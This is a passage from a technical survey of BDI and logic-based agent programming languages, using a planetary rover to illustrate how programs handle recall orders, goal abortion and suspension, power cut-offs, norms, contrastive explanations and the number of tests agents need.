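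Wooldridge sees the loose connection between AGENT-0 and its logic as a drawback. Shoham defines belief and commitment in a formal language, but the interpreter only manipulates data structures that are supposed to respect that logic, without reasoning in it.

### Running a specification in Concurrent MetateM

Michael Fisher's Concurrent MetateM uses the logical specification itself as the program. Its temporal logic treats time as a sequence of moments. The formula ○p means p is true at the next moment, and ◇p means p is true now or at some later moment. Each rule has a condition about the past or present on the left and a consequence about the present or future on the right. Barringer, Fisher and colleagues describe the right-hand side as "an imperative to be obeyed" in *Meta-Reasoning in Executable Temporal Logic*.

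Fisher, in *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework*, gives a small planetary rover as an example:

```
detect(X)  ⇒  ◇explore(X)
true       ⇒  ○(¬explore(mineral) ∨ ¬explore(water))
start      ⇒  ¬explore(mineral) ∨ ¬explore(water)
```

The first rule obliges the rover to explore whatever it detects, sooner or later. The other two forbid it to explore minerals and water at the same moment. To get from one moment to the next, the interpreter does the following:

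1. It collects everything that the ○ rules require of the next moment.
2. It adds any new ◇ obligations to the end of a list of unmet ones.
3. It goes through the list from the top and meets each obligation that is consistent with what it has already settled.
4. It chooses values for anything still open, and carries the unmet obligations forward.

If the interpreter runs into a contradiction, it backtracks to an earlier choice and tries another. The programmer can also supply a function that reorders the list between moments. Fisher ran the rover with the usual order, oldest obligation first, and with a function that always put minerals ahead of water:

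| Moment | Detected | Explored, oldest first | Explored, minerals first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mineral, water | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Mineral, water | Mineral | Mineral |
| 2 | Mineral, water | Water | Mineral |
| 3 | Mineral | Mineral | Mineral |
| 4 | Water | Water | Mineral |
| 5 | Nothing | Mineral | Water |
| 6 | Nothing | Water | Nothing |

If the rover went on detecting minerals, the second version would never explore the water.

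A recall order could also be postponed for ever. Here *home* means driving a stretch towards base, which the rover can't do while exploring. The rule recall ⇒ ◇home adds the order to the rover's list of unmet obligations, and a bad ordering function could always put others first. The rule recall ⇒ ○home takes effect at the next moment, but only for that moment, after which the rover goes back to its unmet obligations.

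The programmer could make the recall permanent with recalled ⇒ ○(recalled ∧ home). However, if the rover still has to explore some water, the specification becomes impossible to satisfy, because the rover must explore at some point and also drive home at every moment from now on. It would probably still get home, since the interpreter handles ○ rules first, but it would violate its specification. The programmer can fix this by weakening the original obligation to detect(X) ⇒ ◇(explore(X) ∨ recalled). Because the program is the specification, the programmer has to write every permitted exception into it.

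In return, the programmer gets a guarantee, which Fisher (2006) reports as a theorem in *METATEM*: an interpreter that tries the oldest obligations first produces a run satisfying the rules if and only if such a run exists. The programmer doesn't have to show separately that the program matches its specification, as they would for a PRS agent and its BDI logic. The rover never explores two things at once because the interpreter enforces that rule at every moment.

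The theorem covers only propositional temporal logic, which has no variables ranging over an unlimited set of objects. Even there, deciding whether a set of rules can be satisfied is PSPACE-complete, as is STRIPS planning. The interpreter may also take a long time to detect that an obligation can't be met, because it stops trying only after 2^(5|R|) moments, where |R| is the size of the rule set. For a set of size 4, this is about a million moments. No complete method exists for full first-order logic, and running a program is then only an attempt to satisfy it.

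Backtracking raises another problem because Concurrent MetateM agents broadcast messages to one another, and an agent is not allowed to backtrack past a message it has sent. Khan points out that physical actions may be irreversible too. If the rover drives down a slope it can't climb and then reaches a contradiction, the interpreter can't undo the drive. Fisher suggests letting an agent finish its search before it sends anything, or giving the search to a separate planning agent while the original agent keeps reacting.

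### Golog and the situation calculus

Golog, short for "Algol in logic", gives the programmer ordinary sequences, loops and procedures, and deliberate choice points. In *Golog*, Levesque, Reiter and Lespérance (1997) suggest using it for high-level control of robots and industrial processes. Its programs refer to a theory of the agent's actions written in the *situation calculus*, a logic for describing change. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. Poss(a, s) means that a is possible in s.

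Suppose the rover has 10 units of charge. The north route to the site uses 6 units, the south route uses 4, and the drive home uses 5:

```
Charge(S₀) = 10

Poss(home, s)  ≡  Charge(s) ≥ 5

Charge(do(a, s)) = c  ≡
      (a = north  ∧  c = Charge(s) − 6)
   ∨  (a = south  ∧  c = Charge(s) − 4)
   ∨  (a = home   ∧  c = Charge(s) − 5)
   ∨  (a is any other action  ∧  c = Charge(s))
```

Similar axioms would cover the other actions. The last line deals with the frame problem, because it states once and for all that no other action changes the charge. The program for a trip is:

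```
(north | south) ; pickUp ; home
```

The bar marks a choice point, where the rover may take either route. Golog has similar notations for choosing an object and for choosing how often to repeat something. A planner with these four actions would have 4³ = 64 three-step sequences to consider, whereas this program allows only two. *IndiGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues) describes the approach as a middle ground between planning and normal programming, in which the programmer controls how much the interpreter has to search. Programs can range from one with no choices to one that amounts to "perform any acceptable actions until the goal holds", which is planning.

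### Searching first or acting step by step

Golog and its successor ConGolog search the whole program before the agent acts. IndiGolog acts step by step unless the programmer asks for a search. Suppose both kinds of interpreter try the left-hand choice first:

| Stage | Searching the whole program | Acting step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considers north, which would leave 4 units, too few to get home | Finds that north is possible, and the rover drives north |
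| 2 | Considers south, which would leave 6 units, enough to get home | Finds that pickUp is possible, and the rover picks up the rock |
| 3 | Has the rover drive south, pick up the rock and drive home | Finds that home is impossible, and the rover is stranded |

Searching before acting saves this rover, but it doesn't suit an agent that will run for years or one that has to look around before it can choose. If the rover has to reach the site to learn whether the rock is loose, it can't work out how to pick it up by searching at base.

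IndiGolog has a *search operator*, Σ, which the programmer can put around any part of a program. The interpreter then looks ahead to the end of that part before it takes the first step. A rover program could run step by step from one trip to the next, but use Σ((north | south) ; pickUp ; home) to look ahead within each trip. A rockfall that the action theory leaves out can still block the chosen route. Lespérance and Ng, in *Integrating Planning into Reactive High-Level Robot Programs*, added a more effective way for IndiGolog to replan when the environment has changed.

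### Recalling a Golog rover

The original Golog has no construct for reacting to a recall order. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque, in *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus*, present the extension that makes one possible. ConGolog programs can run several processes with different priorities, and they can contain *interrupts*, which wait for a condition and then run a piece of program:

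```
⟨ recalled → if atBase then wait else driveLegHome endIf ⟩
    ⟩⟩
⟨ rockKnown → collect ⟩
```

The sign ⟩⟩ gives the upper interrupt priority over the lower one. When the program runs in IndiGolog, the interpreter treats the recall order as an outside event and adds it to its record of what has happened. The condition *recalled* then becomes true, and the upper interrupt takes over, even if the rover is halfway through collecting a rock. The action *wait* is essential because the lower interrupt would resume the interrupted trip if the upper one had nothing to do once the rover reached base.

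This is the clearest recall mechanism of the three designs, since anyone can read the priority in the program. But it doesn't determine how quickly the rover obeys, because each step is one transition in the formal rules, however long the interpreter has to reason before taking it.

That reasoning can become slow. To find out whether the rover is at base, the interpreter can work backwards through every action to the initial situation, a method called *regression*. De Giacomo and colleagues note that this is a poor way to track the current state after millions of actions. The alternative, *progression*, updates the stored facts after each action, but it loses information about the past and isn't possible for every action theory. Applications commonly assume complete knowledge of the initial situation, so anything the interpreter can't derive counts as false, much as in the AgentSpeak rover's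 test `not blocked(north)`.

### What the programmer fixes and what the interpreter decides

| Language | The programmer fixes | The interpreter decides |
|---|---|---|
| AGENT-0 | Which requests to accept, and when each action is possible | Very little: it applies the rules and carries out commitments on time |
| Concurrent MetateM | What must hold at each moment, and what must happen eventually | When to meet each obligation, and anything the rules leave open |
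| Golog family | What each action does, and a program with chosen gaps | How to fill the gaps |

AGENT-0 leaves the least to its interpreter, but the rover's actions are still hard to predict from its program. Shoham expects the agent to get most of its actions from messages it receives while running, so an observer also has to know who will ask for what. A Concurrent MetateM program is more useful for predictions such as "the rover will never explore two things at once" than for predicting the next action. A Golog programmer can choose how predictable the rover is, because every choice point is visible in the program and can be removed to eliminate the uncertainty it creates.

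Khan writes that logic-based languages are usually more expressive and easier to verify than BDI languages, but need more computation and tend to scale poorly. De Giacomo and colleagues add that a BDI agent picks a plan without checking that it can complete the plan. This works when good plans exist for every contingency, but it is risky when a wrong choice can't be undone. The two approaches are compatible, and *Golog Speaks the BDI Language*, by Sardina and Lespérance, shows how to build BDI-style agents in languages like Golog.

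All three designs come from research groups. Shoham's AGENT-0 interpreter was a prototype in Common Lisp, and Wooldridge describes the language as unsuitable for large production systems. A later platform, Agent Factory, kept the commitment rules, as *Modeling and Programming with Commitment Rules in Agent Factory* explains. By 2006 MetateM had versions in Prolog, C++ and Java, and researchers had used it to model railway signalling, patient monitoring and museum guides. The University of Toronto offers Golog interpreters for two versions of Prolog, though the availability of an interpreter is weak evidence that people use it. The university refers requests for the ConGolog code to Lespérance.

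## How can an operator stop, redirect or question a running agent?

A BDI agent handles a recall order like any other event, so whether the rover obeys promptly and without breaking anything depends on plans a programmer wrote before it left base. An operator can also cut the rover's power, restrict it with rules, or ask why it did something.

### A recall order during drilling

Suppose the AgentSpeak rover has a drill, and its programmer adds one plan for cutting a core from a rock and one for recall orders:

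```
@c1  +!core(R) : sample(R,P)
       <- !reach(P); lower_bit; cut; cut; cut; raise_bit;
          !reach(base); drop(R).

@r1  +recall[source(operator)] <- !reach(base).
```

The order arrives as a *tell* message during the first cut. The interpreter processes one message and one event per cycle, so the order may have to wait in the mailbox and then again in the event queue. Even with nothing ahead of it, the order doesn't replace the drilling, because its plan starts a new intention. The rover now alternates between A (coring) and B (going home). If every action finishes before the next cycle begins, the rover does this:

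| Cycle | Event and plan | Step executed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `+recall`, r1 | A: `cut` |
| 2 | none | B: `!reach(base)` |
| 3 | `+!reach(base)`, p3 | A: `cut` |
| 4 | none | B: `drive(north,base)` |

In cycle 4 the rover tries to drive away with its bit in the rock. It would have raised the bit in cycle 5.

Slow actions make this worse, because B can carry on while A waits for its action to finish. If a cut takes a minute, the rover may start driving while the bit is still turning.

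To repair the program, the programmer first changes the selection functions so that a recall goes ahead of all other messages and events. A longer set of plans then replaces r1:

```
@r1[atomic]
     +recall[source(operator)]
       <- .drop_desire(core(_)); .drop_desire(collect(_));
          !secure_drill; !!go_home.

@r2  +!secure_drill <- stop_drill; raise_bit.
@r3  -!secure_drill <- release_bit.
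@r4  +!go_home      <- !reach(base).
```

The underscore matches any rock, so the first two steps remove every coring and collecting goal along with its intention. The similar action `.drop_intention` would miss a goal still in the queue waiting for a plan, and the rover would start it later. The atomic label keeps other intentions from running until the bit is up. The double exclamation mark then starts the drive home as a separate intention without that label, so the rover can still respond to a low battery on the way.

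This rover drops its old goals in cycles 1 and 2, stops the drill in cycle 4, raises the bit in cycle 5 and drives off in cycle 8. It drives off four cycles later than the first version, but the drill is intact.

Several details of the repair are easy to get wrong:

- **The drill motor.** Bordini and Hübner, in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, give a formal rule for dropping a goal. It deletes the goal's intention even if that intention is waiting for an action to finish, but nothing in the rule stops the motor. That is why r2 begins with `stop_drill`. If the drill's own software can't interrupt a cut, the rover has to wait for the cut to end, which is a good reason to keep cuts short.
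- **A jammed bit.** In Jason, only a plan for a goal can have a failure plan. If `raise_bit` were a step of r1 itself, which responds to a new belief, a jam would delete the whole recall intention. The rover would stop work and stay where it was. Because `!secure_drill` is a goal, r3 can release the bit and leave it behind.
- **New work.** Plan p6 sends the rover to collect any sample the operator reports. It needs the extra condition `not recall`, or a late report will send the rover out again.
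- **The next recall.** Someone has to remove the belief `recall` when the rover returns to work, or the next *tell* will add nothing new and the rover will ignore it.

### Why aborting a goal needs its own plans

Plan r1 has to know how to tidy up after every job the rover might be doing. A programmer could instead attach the tidying up to each job. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015), in *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, propose this and distinguish four operations:

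| Operation | What happens to the task | What the rover might do |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | It simply ends | Leave the bit in the rock |
| Abort | It ends, with any clean-up it needs | Raise the bit and empty the core tube |
| Suspend | It pauses, with any clean-up it needs | Raise the bit and record the depth |
| Resume | It continues after any preparation it needs | Lower the bit into the same hole |

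According to the *Class drop_intention* page of Jason's documentation, dropping an intention produces no event, so no clean-up plan can respond. Jason's *Class fail_goal* describes an action that ends a goal as if its plan had failed. A failure plan for `-!core(rock1)` can then clean up, but it runs in the coring intention, so the programmer has to make the drive home wait for it.

Treating an order as a failure also causes confusion. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007), in *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*, point out that failure means the agent couldn't do something that may still need doing, so trying again is reasonable, whereas an abort means the task no longer needs doing. Suppose the rover is programmed to try another spot on the rock when coring fails. If a recall makes the coring goal "fail", the rover will move its drill and start again.

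The agent has to clean up by moving forward to a safe state, because it can't just reverse its steps. A rover, for example, can't put rock back into a hole. What the clean-up requires depends on the plan the agent was using, so Thangarajah and colleagues give each plan an optional *abort-method*, a piece of program that can itself set goals.

The order of clean-up matters when tasks contain other tasks. Suppose the rover is coring as part of a site survey. The abort-method for coring raises the bit, and the one for the survey folds the arm that holds the drill. If the arm folded first, the bit would snap. Harland and colleagues therefore run abort-methods from the bottom up. They suspend tasks from the top down, because the parent's method may determine what happens to the tasks below it. For example, the survey's suspend-method might abort the coring if it has barely begun.

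Before resuming a plan, the agent by default checks a condition that must hold throughout it. If a storm has buried the rock in the meantime, the agent aborts the plan and looks for a different plan.

Harland and colleagues built a prototype in Prolog and showed how to translate their methods into ordinary CAN plans, but they did not prove properties of the result. They also assume that clean-up methods always finish and never fail. Failure is the most important case for a rover with a jammed bit, but the agent just stops executing the failed method and does nothing more.

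### The life cycle of a goal

Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, in *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, describe these changes as movements between four states:

| State | Meaning | Example on the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The agent has the goal but is not yet pursuing it | Core Rock2 later |
| Waiting | The agent is watching a condition it must maintain | Keep enough charge to get home |
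| Active | The agent is pursuing the goal | Core Rock1 |
| Suspended | The agent has paused the goal and may reconsider it | Core Rock1, after a temporary recall |

Only maintenance goals can be in the Waiting state. To abort an active goal, the agent runs the goal's abort-methods and then drops the goal. It drops a pending goal immediately because there is no running plan to clean up after.

In their example, a robot called Alpha is searching for survivors of an air crash. When Alpha finds someone with a broken leg, it suspends its search, helps another robot carry the survivor to base, and then resumes. Later it sets out to help the second robot with another survivor, but on the way it learns that the survivor is already at base, so it aborts the helping goal and returns to its search. When Alpha has 30 minutes of charge left and expects to need at least 15 to get back to its search area,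 it keeps the search suspended and recharges.

In this design, the agent makes all pending changes to its goals' states before it executes another plan step. If a recall suspends the coring goal, the rover can't start another cut before the suspension takes effect. A cut already in progress will continue to the end, because Harland and colleagues let a running action finish. An operator therefore has to know how long the longest action takes to predict the longest delay.

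An operator can also use these operations to redirect an agent without discarding its work. An operator who wants Rock2 first can suspend the goal for Rock1, give the rover the new goal, and resume the old one later. Jason's `.suspend` does the first step. *Class suspend* states that every intention trying to achieve the goal then stops until the program calls `.resume`. The programmer still has to add the step that raises the bit.

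### Cutting the power

All of this works only if the interpreter is working and the programmer planned for recalls. A switch that cuts power to the motors depends on neither, so it would work even after a deadlock like the Remote Agent's.

The switch stops the rover's motors, but it doesn't make the rover safe. The drill bit stays in the rock, and on a slope the rover may roll unless it has brakes that engage when the power fails. It also can't drive back to base, so if a storm is coming it may be stuck somewhere dangerous.

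The program also keeps running if its computer has a separate power supply. Suppose the power goes off while the rover is driving, and the motor software reports that the drive has failed. Plan p7 then retries every minute for as long as the power is off. When an engineer restores the power, the rover may start driving within a minute, without a new order and while the engineer is standing beside it. To prevent this, the switch should also send the program an event that suspends all driving goals until the operator releases them.

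### Rules the agent can and cannot break

Operators can also restrict an agent in advance with *norms*, which are rules about what agents must, may or must not do. Designers can apply a norm through *regimentation*, where the environment blocks forbidden actions, or through *enforcement*, where the agent can break the rule but something detects the violation and imposes a sanction.

A rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste might have to stay at least two metres away from them. To enforce this rule by regimentation, the designer could have the motor controller reject any command that would take the rover closer. The rover then can't break the rule, whatever its plans contain, as long as the controller has the drums' correct positions.

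Suppose several rovers share a narrow pass, and empty rovers must give way to loaded ones. An empty rover can still go first, but a monitor will detect this and enforce the rule by moving the rover to the back of the queue for the charging station.

Regimentation makes an agent easier to predict, because an operator can rule out the forbidden action without reading the program. But it allows only the exceptions the designer thought of. If the controller blocks every movement away from base after a recall, a rover that must first move away from base to avoid a cliff can't return. Regimentation also can't make a recalled rover start back, because it only blocks actions, like a safety shell that only blocks commands.

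Enforcement allows exceptions. An empty rover with a nearly flat battery may be right to take the pass first and accept the penalty. But the sanction comes after the harm, and changes behaviour only if the agent's program takes sanctions into account. A rover whose plans never consider its place in the charging queue will break the rule as often as before. Regimentation is therefore the better choice when a single violation could be disastrous.

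### Answering "why?"

An operator who sees the rover do something odd may want an explanation before deciding whether to stop it. A BDI agent's mental state can help provide one. Jason, for example, can save this state to a file after every reasoning cycle, though an operator can't read thousands of these files in a hurry.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes how to generate short answers from a trace of the agent's actions and a *goal-plan tree*, which shows how each goal divides into alternative plans and each plan into steps. An answer can include what the agent wanted, what it believed, and which of the available options it preferred. Earlier research found that people explain their own choices in similar terms.

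Winikoff's example is an agent fetching coffee. The same method works for a rover that can core a rock, chip it or scoop up loose pieces. Suppose it decides to core and fits a new bit, although it also has a worn one. The operator might ask "Why did you fit the new bit?" or "Why did you fit the new bit and not the worn one?"

| Factor | In the answer to "why?" | In the answer to "why not the worn one?" |
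|---|---|---|
| I wanted to core the rock | Yes | No |
| The drill was working | Yes | No |
| There were no loose pieces to scoop up | Yes | No |
| I prefer coring to chipping | Yes | No |
| I had a new bit | Yes | Yes |
| I prefer a new bit to a worn one | Yes | Yes |

The second question is *contrastive*, because it asks why the agent chose one bit over the other. Either bit would have worked with the same coring plan, so the reasons for choosing that plan can't explain the choice between bits, and the method leaves them out. If the operator doesn't name the alternative, the method finds all the valid alternatives and includes every factor that helps to rule out at least one of them.

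The preferences in these answers can be misleading. When two options were available, the method infers that the agent preferred the one it took. But by default, Jason selects the first applicable plan in the program, so an answer such as "I prefer the north route" may reflect only the order in which the programmer wrote the plans.

### Do explanations help?

Winikoff first measured how much shorter contrastive answers are than full ones, using 1,000 randomly generated goal-plan trees with at least 20 nodes each. He compared the two kinds of answer for every action and every valid alternative. Once full answers had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed about the same however long the full ones became.

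He then ran an online experiment with adults fluent in English. He kept 104 of the 161 responses after removing people who failed attention checks or answered inconsistently. Each participant read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation side by side.

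Participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant difference in the last two. The two groups that received explanations gave them similar ratings for quality and level of detail.

Trust differed more clearly. On a five-point scale, people who read contrastive explanations had a median trust of 3.5 in the robot and 3.67 in the drone, while people who read full explanations had medians between 3 and 3.2 for both systems. These two differences were statistically significant. The group without explanations had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. In two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were also less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

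Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust. The wording may also have contributed. In two of the drone situations, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation mentioned a task to "guide the first responder", which the contrastive version left out. Readers who noticed the wrong task might well have trusted the drone less, although this can't explain the result for the pancake robot.

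A poorly chosen alternative can also spoil a contrastive explanation. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, its contrastive explanation was only "I did this because I have a spatula." The unstated alternative was tossing the pancake, so the explanation left out that the first side was ready. Participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative.

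The study is weak evidence about operators because both systems behaved sensibly throughout. Higher trust is good if the system deserves it, but an operator also needs explanations that reveal when something is wrong. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. In that study, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding, but they did help people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

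An operator may also want to ask about something the rover hasn't done. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a BDI rover in a nuclear waste store that could answer "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" A separate component would make the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out and report what prevented it, such as a drum too close to the waypoint. This would require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle, and the design had not yet been implemented in 2022. With this feature, an operator could ask "Can you get home from here?" before sending a recall, and might find that the rover wrongly believes both routes are blocked.

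## How many tests does a BDI agent need?

The first version of the rover's recall plan would have passed a test in which the order arrived while the rover was idle. Only a test in which the order arrived while the bit was in the rock would have exposed the mistake. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) counted the possible runs of a BDI program and concluded that testing a whole BDI system is not feasible. Winikoff later reached a more hopeful conclusion about a weaker standard of testing.

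### Counting the runs of one goal

The count uses the goal-plan tree, in which a goal succeeds if any one of its plans succeeds, but a plan succeeds only if all its actions and sub-goals do. A *path* through the tree is one complete run, defined by the plans the agent tried, their order, and the actions that failed.

The "all paths" standard requires a set of tests to exercise every path at least once, so the smallest adequate number of tests is the number of paths. This is demanding, but Winikoff and Cranefield argue that it suits agents because an agent's earlier actions can affect the results of later ones. For example, gripping a rock may work differently after a failed attempt has pushed the rock deeper into the sand.

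Suppose the rover has two plans for getting hold of a rock, A (grip it from above) and B (grip it from the side). It may try either first, and if that fails it tries the other, as JACK and CAN would. If each plan is a single action and × marks a failure, there are six paths:

```
successful:   A       A× B      B      B× A
failing:      A× B×   B× A×
```

If each plan has two actions, moving the arm and closing the gripper, it can still succeed in only one way, but it can fail in two.

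- The first plan succeeds: 2 paths, one for each plan.
- The first plan fails and the second succeeds: 2 orders × 2 ways to fail = 4 paths.
- Both plans fail: 2 orders × 2 ways × 2 ways = 8 paths.

That makes 6 successful paths and 8 failing ones. Without failure handling, the run would end as soon as the first plan failed:

| Actions per plan | Successful, no failure handling | Failing, no failure handling | Successful, with failure handling | Failing, with failure handling |
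|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| ℓ | 2 | 2ℓ | 2 + 2ℓ | 2ℓ² |

Without failure handling, each extra action adds one failing path per plan. With failure handling, each way the first plan can fail can be followed by any outcome of the second, so the number of failing paths through the first is multiplied by the number of outcomes of the second.

### Larger trees

Winikoff and Cranefield extend the count to trees of any depth. Every goal has j plans, and every plan above the lowest level has k sub-goals, with ℓ actions before, between and after them. The lowest plans have ℓ actions and no sub-goals. Let S be the number of successful paths and F the number of failing ones, and let d count the layers of goals from the bottom:

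```
lowest plans:   S(p₀)  =  1
                F(p₀)  =  ℓ

goals:          S(g_d) =  Σ (i = 1 to j)  j!/(j−i)! × F(p_{d−1})^(i−1) × S(p_{d−1})
                F(g_d) =  j! × F(p_{d−1})^j

higher plans:   S(p_d) =  S(g_d)^k
                F(p_d) =  ℓ + (F(g_d) + ℓ × S(g_d)) × (1 + S(g_d) + … + S(g_d)^(k−1))
```

In the formula for S(g_d), i is the number of plans the agent tries. The first i − 1 fail, the last one succeeds, and j!/(j−i)! is the number of ways to choose and order these i plans. A goal fails only if all j plans fail, which can happen in j! orders.

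Take j = k = 2 and ℓ = 1. A plan one level up then consists of an action, a sub-goal, an action, a sub-goal and an action, and each sub-goal has the 4 successful and 2 failing paths found above. The plan succeeds in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at each of its five steps in turn, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + (4 × 2) + (4 × 4) = 31 ways. Continuing upwards:

| Part of the tree | Successful, no failure handling | Failing, no failure handling | Successful, with failure handling | Failing, with failure handling |
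|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest goal | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Plan with two such sub-goals | 4 | 13 | 16 | 31 |
| Goal with two such plans | 8 | 26 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| Plan with two such sub-goals | 64 | 307 | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 |
| Top goal | 128 | 614 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹³ |

The tree has only 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, and a run with no failures uses just 13 of the actions. Testing every path at a thousand tests a second would take nearly 800 years. A tree with 259 goals and 518 plans has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ paths, or about 8 × 10¹² if the agent doesn't handle failures.

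Many of these paths involve an implausible number of failures, but excluding them still leaves too many to test. For a tree with 91 goals, Winikoff and Cranefield counted about 9 × 10⁴⁷ runs in which at most 10% of the actions fail.

### Ordinary programs and a real application

The BDI program with 62 actions has about 3,500 times as many paths as the maximum for an ordinary procedural program of the same size without loops. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated this maximum. A sequence of three-way choices gives the most paths, because each choice uses three statements and triples the number of paths. With 62 statements, the maximum is 3²⁰ × 2, or about 7 × 10⁹. Few ordinary programs come near their maximum. Of the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, only 32 have the maximum of 12 paths, and the median is 4.

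The comparison was a little unfair because the ordinary programs had no way to handle errors. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) gave them exception handlers, which catch an error and run other code, but the BDI programs still had more paths.

Winikoff and Cranefield also checked their model against working software. They built two small trees in JACK and forced the interpreter to make every possible choice. It produced exactly the runs the model predicted, 6 for one tree and 162 for the other.

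Next they analysed the goal-plan tree of an application at Daimler that used BDI agents to run business processes. It has 57 goals, and the agent chooses between plans only at the bottom of the tree. The number of paths depends on how many actions each plan contains, which the published diagram doesn't show. With one action per plan there are about 1.6 × 10¹² paths, and with four about 1.3 × 10²¹. Even the smaller number is far too many to test, but it is lower than the number for the uniform tree with 21 goals, so the uniform trees may overstate the problem for real programs.

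### Covering every branch

A common but weaker standard is *branch coverage*, which requires the tests to cover every branch of the program at least once, but not every combination of branches. *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016) found that this takes 78 tests for the program with 62 actions and 808 for the one with 518 plans. A team could realistically run that many.

The 2017 paper gives higher figures for the same programs, 141 and 1,585. The formulas produce these numbers if the tests must also cover goals that fail because no remaining plan is applicable. This can happen to the rover, for example when a steep slope and a low battery rule out its other ways of gripping a rock. The 2017 figures are therefore the better guide.

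| Plans per goal | Plans | BDI program, 2016 count | BDI program, 2017 count | Ordinary program of equal size | The same, with exception handlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 78 | 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 2 | 518 | 808 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 3 | 273 | 2,961 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
| 3 | 471 | 4,767 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

The last column shows the most tests an ordinary program could need if 1% of its statements were exception handlers, a share Winikoff took from studies of real code. In one of the four cases, the ordinary program could need more tests than the BDI program. The number of plans per goal affects the number of tests more than the size of the program does. The program with 273 plans needs about four times as many tests as the one with 518. Switching off failure handling greatly reduces the number of paths but makes little difference to branch coverage.

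Winikoff stresses that branch coverage is only a minimum even for ordinary software. It is a weaker safeguard for an agent, because an early failure can change what happens later. Suppose the rover first tries to grip a rock and, if that fails, digs it out. It then drives home by the north route or, if that is blocked, by the south. Four tests cover every branch:

| Test | Getting the rock | Getting home |
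|---|---|---|
| 1 | The grip holds | North is blocked, south works |
| 2 | The grip slips, digging works | North works |
| 3 | The grip slips, digging fails | Not attempted |
| 4 | The grip holds | North and south are both blocked |

In the four tests, the rover never digs and then takes the south route. If digging uses 25% of a full battery and the south route needs 80%, the rover will pass all four tests but run out of power on its way home when it does both. Testing all seven paths would reveal the fault.

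Some developers' tests fall well short even of branch coverage. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined existing tests for programs built around language models. The tests fully covered 14 of 98 conditions that control how these programs orchestrate their agents, and missed 62 altogether.

### What the counts say about predictability

The path counts rest on several simplifying assumptions, which don't all push the result in the same direction.

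| Assumption | Likely effect on the count |
|---|---|
| The tree is uniform, with equal numbers of plans and sub-goals throughout | Too high or too low, depending on the program |
| The agent may try a goal's plans in any order | Too high if the order is fixed |
| Any action may fail, whatever happened before | Too high if some failures can't occur together |
| A goal always has an applicable plan until the agent has tried them all | Too low |
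| The agent pursues one goal at a time, with no parallel intentions | Too low |
| The program has no loops | Too low |

An agent needs far fewer tests if it always tries a goal's two plans in the same order. The tree with 62 actions would then have about 55 million paths instead of 25 trillion, and testing them all at a thousand tests a second would take about 15 hours. Jason's default of taking the first applicable plan therefore makes an agent easier to test, although the order can still vary as context conditions become true or false.

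Parallel intentions have the opposite effect. Two runs of 13 actions each can interleave in 10,400,600 ways, even if nothing fails. Loops can add even more paths. The AgentSpeak rover retries a failed journey every minute for as long as it keeps failing, so it has infinitely many paths unless the tester sets a limit.

Even when the count is large, someone who knows which action has just failed and which plan the interpreter prefers can predict the agent's next step from the tree, but not the whole run, because nobody knows in advance which actions will fail.

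Whether a run will succeed may be easier to predict than which actions the agent will take. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated that if each action has a 5% chance of failing, the top goal of the tree with 91 goals fails 72% of the time without failure handling and 0.81% of the time with it.

This makes testing harder in one respect, since failing paths outnumber successful ones but seldom occur, so a tester who just runs the program will rarely see one. A successful run can also be wrong. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that a traffic controller may achieve its goal by turning every light at a junction green.

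A recall order adds more cases to test because it can arrive before, between or after the actions of any path. Even a run of 13 actions without failures has 14 such moments. Testing the recall only once on each branch would miss most combinations of path and moment.

### Generating better tests

Since nobody can run every test, researchers have looked for ways to choose or produce useful ones. The simplest is to base tests on what the agent is supposed to do. Jason programmers can write tests as goals in AgentSpeak, using a feature that a JaCaMo tutorial describes as new in 2022. *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2022) derives tests from short descriptions of what users and the system need, and reports requirements that an existing application did not meet.

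In *Agent Design Consistency Checking via Planning*, Yadav, Thangarajah and Sardina check an agent's design for mistakes before anyone writes the program. They give a planner the design and a required scenario, and the planner searches for a run that contains the scenario's steps in the right order. In their example, a bookshop must check its stock before taking payment, but the selling agent's design has no stock check, so no run fits the scenario. Unlike earlier methods, theirs handled loops, and it was faster and solved more cases in experiments on over 16,000 random designs.

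However, finding one suitable run doesn't show that the others are safe. If the scenario is "recall, raise the bit, drive home", the planner may find a run in which the rover does this, even if the design also allows it to drive off before raising the bit.

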